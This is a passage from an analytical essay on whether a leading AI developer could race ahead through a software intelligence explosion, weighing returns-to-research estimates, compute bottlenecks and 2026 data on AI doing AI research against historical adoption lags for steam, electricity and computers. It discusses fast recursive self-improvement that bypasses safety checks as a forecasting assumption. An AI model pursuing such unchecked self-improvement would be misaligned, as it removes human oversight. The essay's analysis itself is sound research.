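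All of the jumps also assume a complete training run. If the project stopped training after four weeks on its tenfold machines, it would have used about three times the crossover compute, and its effective compute would have risen about fivefold instead of 25-fold. That increase equals seven months of progress, two of which come from the method.

If the leader does the full training run, a rival with equal machines that learns of the method when the leader finishes would need about four months to train its own version. A rival that never learns of the method would reach the same level through ordinary progress in about the same time, but the leader would have advanced further by then.

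## Whether the gain would feed on itself

A rival with equal machines that learns of the method needs about four months to catch up, but only if both projects keep working at the usual pace. The best argument for a decisive lead is that the leader might speed up. If its new model can do AI research, the leader spends those four months improving its software several times faster than before, and each improvement gives it better automated researchers, or more of them. It would have plenty to start with, since *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards.

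If automated research is five times as fast as ordinary research, the leader will have made 20 months of ordinary progress by the time the rival reaches the leader's starting point four months later. If the rival takes a year because it has to get there without the method, the leader will have made five years of ordinary progress.

The argument works only if the gain carries the leader past the point where AI can replace human researchers while its rivals' models still can't. Well before that point, the same gain produces only a better research assistant. Once the rivals have automated their research too, they remain four months behind. The gap in ability then widens if progress is speeding up and narrows if it is slowing down. If AI improving AI software keeps progress speeding up on a fixed stock of hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

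### The returns parameter

Eth and Davidson explain the condition for such an explosion with a simple model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same machines can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

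Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number of papers needed grows by half each time. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. No real system could do that, because there must be a limit to what software can get out of a given machine. But progress can speed up for a while if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

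The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work, and a workforce that has also doubled finishes it in the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Doublings took about six months when Eth and Davidson wrote.

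| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months |

An r above 1 matters a lot in the long run but less at the beginning. Even at r = 3, the first month brings only one doubling. For a lead within weeks, the initial speed of automated research matters more than whether it later accelerates. At r = 0.7, where progress slows over time, the leader still gets a 32-fold improvement in ten months.

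Researchers can estimate r today by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in human research effort. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates from Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method used in planning problems), 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for solving logic puzzles. The highest estimate comes from a field where Grace had found slow progress, but a slow field can have a high r if research effort hardly grew.

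Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out post-training, the tools built around a model, and abilities that earlier models didn't have at all. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because hardware grew during the period the data covers but wouldn't grow in their scenario. Each upward adjustment could be as large as a factor of two, so whether the answer is above or below 1 depends as much on their judgement about the adjustments as on the data.

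### How much progress in how little time

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns such estimates into a forecast. Its starting scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In the simulations, this initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The returns parameter ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls as software approaches its limits, which lie between a millionfold and a 10¹⁶-fold improvement in efficiency.

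| Total AI progress, at recent rates | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The four-month column fits this question best because it matches the rival's delay. If the forecast is right, a leader that crosses the threshold first has a 40% chance of gaining at least three years of progress within those four months. Three years of progress corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

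Bostrom thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Forethought is more conservative and thinks progress over the year could easily average three times the recent pace and might exceed ten times, but rules out thirty times without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Thirty years of progress in one year would require an efficiency gain of about thirty orders of magnitude.

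The first few weeks look even less dramatic. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. With compute fixed, an eightfold speed-up in software makes total progress four times as fast as before, so four weeks bring 16 weeks of ordinary progress. At the top of the range of speed-ups, four weeks bring about 15 months of progress, before any further acceleration, while at the bottom progress is no faster than it is now.

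There is little evidence for the speed-up. The estimate comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers, who gave answers for total progress from twofold to 20-fold, averaging fivefold. When they were asked about separate sources of speed-up, the average rose to 14-fold. The scenario assumes that nobody stops to understand the new systems, check their safety or consult a lawyer. But it leaves out any growth in compute after automation, which would speed progress further.

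The three-month training run is another limit. Eth and Davidson answer that the leader could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. This works less well with a hardware-gated improvement, because the gain depends on how much compute the run uses. A run a third as long on the same machines uses a third of the compute, and with the gain exponent of 0.4 used earlier, the method's gain also shrinks by a factor of about 1.6. To improve within weeks, the leader would mostly have to rely on better tools, better prompts and short rounds of extra training.

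### The compute bottleneck

As Hanson inferred, automated researchers might soon have more ideas than compute to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

pace of progress = (0.5 L^p + 0.5 K^p)^(1/p)

Here L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both set to 1 at today's level. The number p describes how well one can replace the other. If p is negative, research needs both, and L^p shrinks toward zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, the pace therefore can't exceed 0.5^(1/p), which is 32 times today's pace for p = −0.2 and less than 6 times for p = −0.4. The last column below shows the pace the formula gives for the forecast's 900-fold increase in labour.

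| p | Fastest possible pace with unlimited labour | Pace with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 30 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

The figure of −0.4 comes from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which Epoch AI cited in arguing that a software explosion could end early. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A project that reaches the maximum pace later slows down, because further ideas are harder to find and take more experiments.

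Forethought has several replies. Economists estimated p from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the scenario changes it by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because people eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. A factory may take years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might do so in days or weeks. They could also choose projects that need few experiments, stop failing experiments early and catch mistakes before using any compute.

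Forethought also doubts the speed limits that strongly negative values of p imply. At p = −0.4, trillions of perfect researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as today. Forethought considers any limit below ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so it puts p between −0.2 and 0. It says the choice of p within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with 900-fold growth, the formula gives about 10 times today's pace at p = −0.2 and 30 times at p = 0, a difference that matters if the lead has to come within weeks.

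Another reply is that a fixed supply of compute doesn't fix the number of experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic might say that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving at the usual rate over the past decade, even though developers could run fewer and fewer of these experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that steady improvement came from applying two older changes at larger scale. That weakens Forethought's answer, because discovery itself may have slowed without showing up in the trend.

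In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off inside AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They report an elasticity of substitution, σ, where p = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is above 1, compute and labour can replace each other. If it is below 1, scarce compute holds research back however much labour there is. A software explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

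Their main estimate was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. But when they measured experiments relative to the size of the largest models, instead of using raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support nearly opposite conclusions. The 2.58 estimate also dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

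Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, the data that matter most here, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run is the same every year, which leaves little evidence of how companies respond when that number changes. OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests a much higher ratio. A higher but constant ratio wouldn't affect the result, but a ratio that changed over the decade could.

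### When improvements depend on scale

Software improvements that need more hardware make this feedback harder to predict. If past software progress depended on growing compute, the record overstates what researchers can achieve on a fixed stock of machines. Using an earlier version of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought puts the total gain in software efficiency between 2017 and 2025 at about 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, or a doubling about every 7 months. For somebody who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, the gain was 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so without another discovery of that size, doublings at fixed compute would take far longer.

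Since r is proportional to the rate of software progress, this correction would reduce an estimate of 1.4 to about 0.75, which means progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The correction may partly duplicate the reduction that Eth and Davidson had already made for fixed hardware. They too recognised that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do if the scale stopped changing.

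Most estimates of r assume that software efficiency rises about threefold a year. The tenfold rate in Epoch AI's 2026 review would by itself roughly double r. However, the review argues that existing models badly overstate the importance of research effort because they ignore growth in training compute as a source of software progress. It concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though not impossible. It adds that if better data explains more of the progress than scale does, automated researchers might get around the compute bottleneck by producing better training data.

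If more compute does open up new pools of algorithms, scale dependence could instead make an explosion more likely. Forethought imagines one that begins only when training runs reach 10³² FLOP. The automated researchers could then find many algorithms that had no value at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the easy ones would still be undiscovered. Forethought loosely compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do things no other primate's can.

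This is close to the situation of a project that has just received much larger machines. If its model can do research, the project gains new ideas to try and new researchers at the same time, and progress could be very fast until the easy ideas run out. But the project would have trouble testing those ideas. Several replies to the argument that compute would limit progress depend on extrapolating from small experiments, which is least reliable for a method that looks useless below its crossover point. Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

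Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks gives a 10 to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's review, which predicts strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress of the same size. The forecast in the table counts each year of ordinary progress as a tenfold gain, so it implies a chance of between 20 and 60%. People who disagree about the mechanism therefore still mostly regard such a gain as a serious possibility that probably won't happen.

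### Measurements from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works without any human). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but none had reached AL5.

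A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 in the most detailed breakdown. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of Claude's contribution. Because Anthropic used its own model to grade that model's contribution, the results are weak evidence for the exact percentage, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading.

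The index measures who does the work, which is only weak evidence of how fast it goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up tasks it shares with people, or smaller, since people still supervise the tasks it leads. The time taken by the remaining work limits the overall gain, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to remove 90% of the time that research now takes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

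Spending at OpenAI on coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test code on their own, has also risen quickly. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher spent near zero on them in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

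METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, looked at output in a small case, a competition in which volunteers train a small language model as quickly as possible. Their 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% of extra speed takes a human about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, which by that estimate would pay people for a speed-up of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

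*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. It saves work at first, but people still have to pick the rest. If better models reach higher branches, the contribution grows again, so a poor result where the easy improvements have already been found doesn't show that the feedback will stay weak.

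*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the available figures to test whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or machines. It multiplies three quantities: how much software improves as research effort grows, how much a better model adds to research effort, and how much better software improves the model. Progress would keep accelerating only if the product exceeded 1. The first quantity is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index for every 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency. Each additional index point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

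The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about tenfold to pass the test. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be getting stronger.

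This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's review suggests, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% and the estimated 9% exceeds it. But the 9% is based on a self-reported fourfold gain, which is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give 2 to 4% per point, below the threshold under either assumption. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026) about an earlier version, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

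The paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that process until it needs no compute, total efficiency only doubles, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other. Such short accelerations seem likely, because AI is much better at some parts of research than others. It does best where software can check the result quickly, as in making code run faster, and worst where testing an idea requires a large training run.

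A project could achieve a lasting acceleration in the skills that improve algorithms without a similar acceleration in its AI's other abilities. According to the paper, this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in programming, mathematics and games, and slower ones in work that is harder to check. To prevail over all its rivals, the project would also need AI that is good at negotiation, manufacturing, military planning and other work that can't be tested quickly.

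## How long new technologies have taken to pay off

An AI that was good at manufacturing and planning would change little until factories and offices used it. With earlier technologies, this step often took longer than a working life. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added most to British productivity after 1850. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, and the large gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s. Here, "adoption lag" means the whole time from when a technology becomes usable to when its effects appear in output. Economists who compare countries use the term more narrowly, for the time between invention and adoption.

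Economists were studying the slow spread of new technologies by the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches traced how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn. In 1987 Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, examined this puzzle of rapid innovation alongside disappointing productivity growth in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and thought it had a precedent. In a longer version of the paper (David 1989), he wrote that people in 1900 might well have made Solow's remark about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

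### From line shafts to separate motors

A typical factory of the 1880s had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. Turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a broken line shaft could stop a whole room.

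The owners of the first electric factories kept this arrangement, replacing the steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use "group drive", in which machines were divided into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in some 40 departments. A department with no work could stop its shafts, and a factory with group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

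The larger gains came from "unit drive", where each machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, engineers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also run cranes where the belts had been, let daylight in through the roof, and construct lighter buildings. A faulty motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from manufacturers who were satisfied enough with their motors to speak about them at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but even a 10% gain would have been worth far more than the coal.

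The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 electricity's share of factory power more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade output per hour rose by 72%. Devine attributes the delay to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, becoming the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. Nobody counted how many factories used it, so he inferred the date from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

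Output per unit of capital fell until 1919. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, attributes part of this fall to factories that added motors while their old belts and engines stood idle. It also reports that manufacturing productivity, measured against all inputs together, grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. About half of this acceleration was statistically associated with growth in industries' motor capacity. Electrification may not have caused all of that half, because the best electric factories appeared first in booming industries, which were putting up new buildings anyway.

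### Why factories waited

Old equipment can be worth running long after something better exists. Suppose a steam-driven factory costs 100 a year to run and an electric one costs 80, and that building either adds 40 a year in interest and wear. Somebody starting from nothing would choose electricity, which costs 120 a year in total rather than 140. An owner who has already paid for a steam-driven factory would keep it, because running it costs only 100 a year and switching to electricity would cost 120. The owner will switch when the old plant wears out, or when electric factories improve enough to justify the cost of a new building.

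The invented figures match what utilities found when they tried to sell power to factories. Devine says that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, so the utilities had more success with firms that were building new plants. Wengenroth (1993) notes in *How They Won the Market* that electricity could hardly compete with steam on energy costs where steam was already established. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

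Much of what made motors useful also had to be invented or improved. Toolmakers had built their machines for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to separate motors. An engineer complained that year that machine tools needed a complete redesign, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Direct-current motors could change speed easily, but they were heavier and more expensive, and they gave off sparks. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but ran well at only one speed, which suited factories better once their machines had become more specialised.

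Cheap power from outside came later still. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 they were buying electricity for 57% of their capacity, after steam turbines and larger networks had made central power stations more economical.

Finally, people had to learn how to use the new system. Moving machines into a better order meant changing buildings, jobs and the flow of materials, and architects and engineers worked much of this out one site at a time. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free, because having motors did not by itself make a factory more productive. According to the summary of David's paper, knowledge also spread quickly between the many small firms that designed factories, so none could earn much by learning first.

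The engineer H. C. Spaulding pointed out in 1891 that electricity was the best way to distribute power inside a factory, so ignorance of the basic idea explains little of the delay. Each improvement was worth more after the others had arrived, which gave everybody a reason to wait. For example, a toolmaker had little reason to redesign a lathe until customers wanted motors, but customers gained less from motors without a redesigned lathe.

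### Steam and computers

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam contributed each year to growth in British output per worker, including both railways and the engines that drove machinery.

| Period | Steam's contribution, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

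Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, but in the published version of the paper (Crafts 2004) he says the peak came about a hundred years after Watt. Both figures describe the same peak, since 1850 and 1870 are 81 and 101 years after the 1769 patent.

Devine notes that the change from water power to steam required nothing like the redesign of factories that electrification did, but steam was still slow to pay off because the early engines were not good enough. Near Manchester, a horsepower of steam cost a textile mill £20.40 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830, when British water wheels supplied as much power as steam engines. The price fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, after better boilers had made high-pressure engines practical. For the same work, engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, and an engine of the mid-nineteenth century burned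 5.

Railways were much quicker. The first major line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Railways already contributed 0.16 points a year in 1830–1850, and accounted for about two-thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. So a new application can spread within twenty years, even if the technology behind it took sixty years to reach that point.

Crafts compared steam's contribution to growth with that of computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States. Between 1974 and 1990, the period of Solow's complaint, the newer technologies added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, which was half of the total and more than steam added at its peak. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust for the rising quality of computers, but the newer technologies remain ahead after subtracting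 about 0.2 points for this. Between 1996 and 2001 they contributed 1.79 points of the 2.43% annual growth. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people had expected so much of computers so soon.

The faster growth did not last. In a set of slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021.

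The lag fell from 80 years or more for steam to about 40 for electricity, but whether it fell again for computers depends on the starting date. It was about 25 years from the first microprocessors, around 1970, but about 45 years from the early 1950s, when firms could first buy computers. Any comparison with AI has the same difficulty, because one can start counting with the neural networks of the 1980s, the Transformer of 2017 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

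### Adoption lags across countries

Three famous technologies are a small sample, and economists may remember them because their lags were long. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 47 years after its invention, with a standard deviation of 39 years. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45 years.

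Comin and Hobijn estimated these lags from the curve of each technology's use over time in each country. In their model, adopting new versions of a technology brings large gains at first and smaller ones later, so the curve bends. The position of the bend indicates how long ago the country began using the technology. The method gave precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18%.

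Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, extended this approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their results are as follows:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
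| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have become shorter. In the trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to all the technologies they studied, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented. Extending this trend to ChatGPT, treated as a 2022 invention, gives a lag of about eight years. Their separate trend for technologies invented since 1990 gives less than two years.

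The shorter figure is weak evidence about AI. That group contains only generations of mobile network, and the data count everybody who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The data also end in 2023, so they leave out countries that will adopt a 2009 technology late and can't show a lag of 40 years for it. Solar power had to become much cheaper before it spread, and its lag was longer than electricity's even though solar power was invented 72 years later.

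An adoption lag in this narrower sense also ends well before the technology transforms a country's economy. For example, a country can count as having adopted electricity decades before most of its factories reorganise around it.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay in productivity figures comes from how statisticians count investment. If a firm buys a machine, they count it as part of the economy's output that year. If its staff instead spend time worth the same amount on redesigning their work and learning a new system, the firm may gain something just as valuable, but statisticians mostly record only that it sold less.

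In the following invented example, a firm has 100 units of labour a year and at first produces goods worth 100. For two years it uses a tenth of its labour to reorganise around a new technology. It then returns all its labour to production and sells goods worth 112 a year. By then it has invested 20 units in its new way of working, which wears out or becomes outdated like a machine. The last column counts that investment as output while the firm is making it, and afterwards adds 4 a year to inputs for using it.

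| Period | Goods sold | Productivity in the statistics | Productivity with the hidden investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 onward | 112 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

Official statistics show productivity falling by 10% and then jumping by 24%. When the hidden investment is counted, productivity doesn't fall at all and then rises by 8%. A graph of the official figures therefore dips before it rises, roughly like the letter J. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) modeled this effect in the United States. It estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed, after correcting for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software. An earlier version (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found that the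 effects of AI-related investment were small but growing.

If this is right, firms did better in the early years of computing than the statistics showed. But correcting the statistics doesn't make the benefits arrive sooner. In the example, customers still get fewer goods for two years, and the firm needs enough money to last that long.

Kristina McElheran and three co-authors looked for the same pattern inside firms in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). They worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, focusing on AI used in production. Firms that adopted it saw productivity and profits fall in the short run, while their stocks of unfinished goods and investment in robots rose. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived went on to grow faster.

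In the simple comparison, productivity was about 1.3 percentage points lower after adoption. When the team corrected for firms choosing whether to adopt AI, the estimated loss grew to around 60 points. The typical adopter is unlikely to have lost more than half its productivity, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, where about a third of the loss came from abandoning established routines for managing production, such as tracking performance against targets. The later gains are less certain than the early losses because firms that failed in the meantime are missing from the comparison.

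### AI use and its effects in 2026

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electric motors. In September 2026, less than four years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in seven people in the world. These users needed no new wiring or buildings because the service runs on phones and computers they already had. However, the count can include people who use it only once a week for something minor, such as finding a recipe.

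Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In US Census Bureau surveys, which count a firm as an AI user however little it uses, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve that economists often fit to the spread of a technology, rising slowly at first and fastest in the middle, it will reach 50% in late 2029. Both projections use only two surveys, taken eight months apart. For comparison, electric motors took about ten years to go from 25% to 53% of factory drive capacity, though that measures capacity rather than the share of firms using them.

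Large companies are further along in adopting AI, but many report no profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Firms may still be in the low part of a J-curve, or many of their projects may not be worth doing, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right. The 37% figure would also stay the same if firms that already had some benefit were now getting twice as much.

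Software is the most favourable case for AI, since the work is already digital and programmers adopt new tools quickly. Even there, most of the gain does not reach customers. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Some of the extra activity may go into larger or better releases, which a count of releases would miss. But people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and this work limits how often they can release anything, as Anthropic has also found. The downloads suggest that demand for new software is another limit, since faster programming doesn't give users more time to try new applications.

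### AI as Normal Technology

The fullest case that AI will follow the historical pattern is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption and the slower changes in how organisations work. Rapid progress at one stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress at the next. For example, a model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so passing is weak evidence of how much of a lawyer's work the model can do.

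Some products also need experience in the real world to become reliable. Developers of self-driving cars had impressive demonstrations long before they had a taxi service. They then had to expand it gradually, because each new city brought unfamiliar situations and a mistake could kill somebody. A faster computer can shorten the software's training, but it can't provide years of safe driving on public roads.

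The essay finds adoption slowest where errors do the most harm, as in medicine and criminal justice. Many systems for predicting people's behaviour in these fields use decades-old statistical methods. One of the essay's examples is a tool from the American company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. After a few such failures, hospitals have good reason to adopt new products slowly.

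Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that people have taken up AI quickly by looking at how much they use it. In an August 2024 survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it for between 0.5 and 3.5% of all working hours. Occasionally asking a chatbot a question is closer to putting one electric lamp in a steam-driven factory than to rebuilding the factory.

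These figures are from before AI agents could program for hours on their own and before companies began to spend heavily on them. AI companies are unusual employers, but the jump in OpenAI's spending on coding agents during 2026 suggests that a skilled organisation can change how it works within months if it wants to.

The comparison with electricity has a weakness too. Much of the delay in American factories came from buildings and machines that lasted for decades. A firm that does its work on computers has less to replace, and a new competitor that organises itself around AI from the start has nothing to replace. It would be like a new factory built in 1910, except that it could open within weeks. On the other hand, according to the summary of David's paper, a firm's data and procedures don't wear out as machines do. A firm can therefore keep an old way of handling information for as long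 as people put up with it, whereas the owner of an old factory eventually has to rebuild.

I would therefore be wary of using forty years, or any other historical average, as a forecast for AI. The argument that organisations have to change before AI pays off is better supported than any particular estimate of the delay. The 2026 figures for profits and software releases fit that argument well. The speed of change inside AI companies suggests that the gap between the slowest and quickest organisations may become very large.

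### Early users and the whole economy

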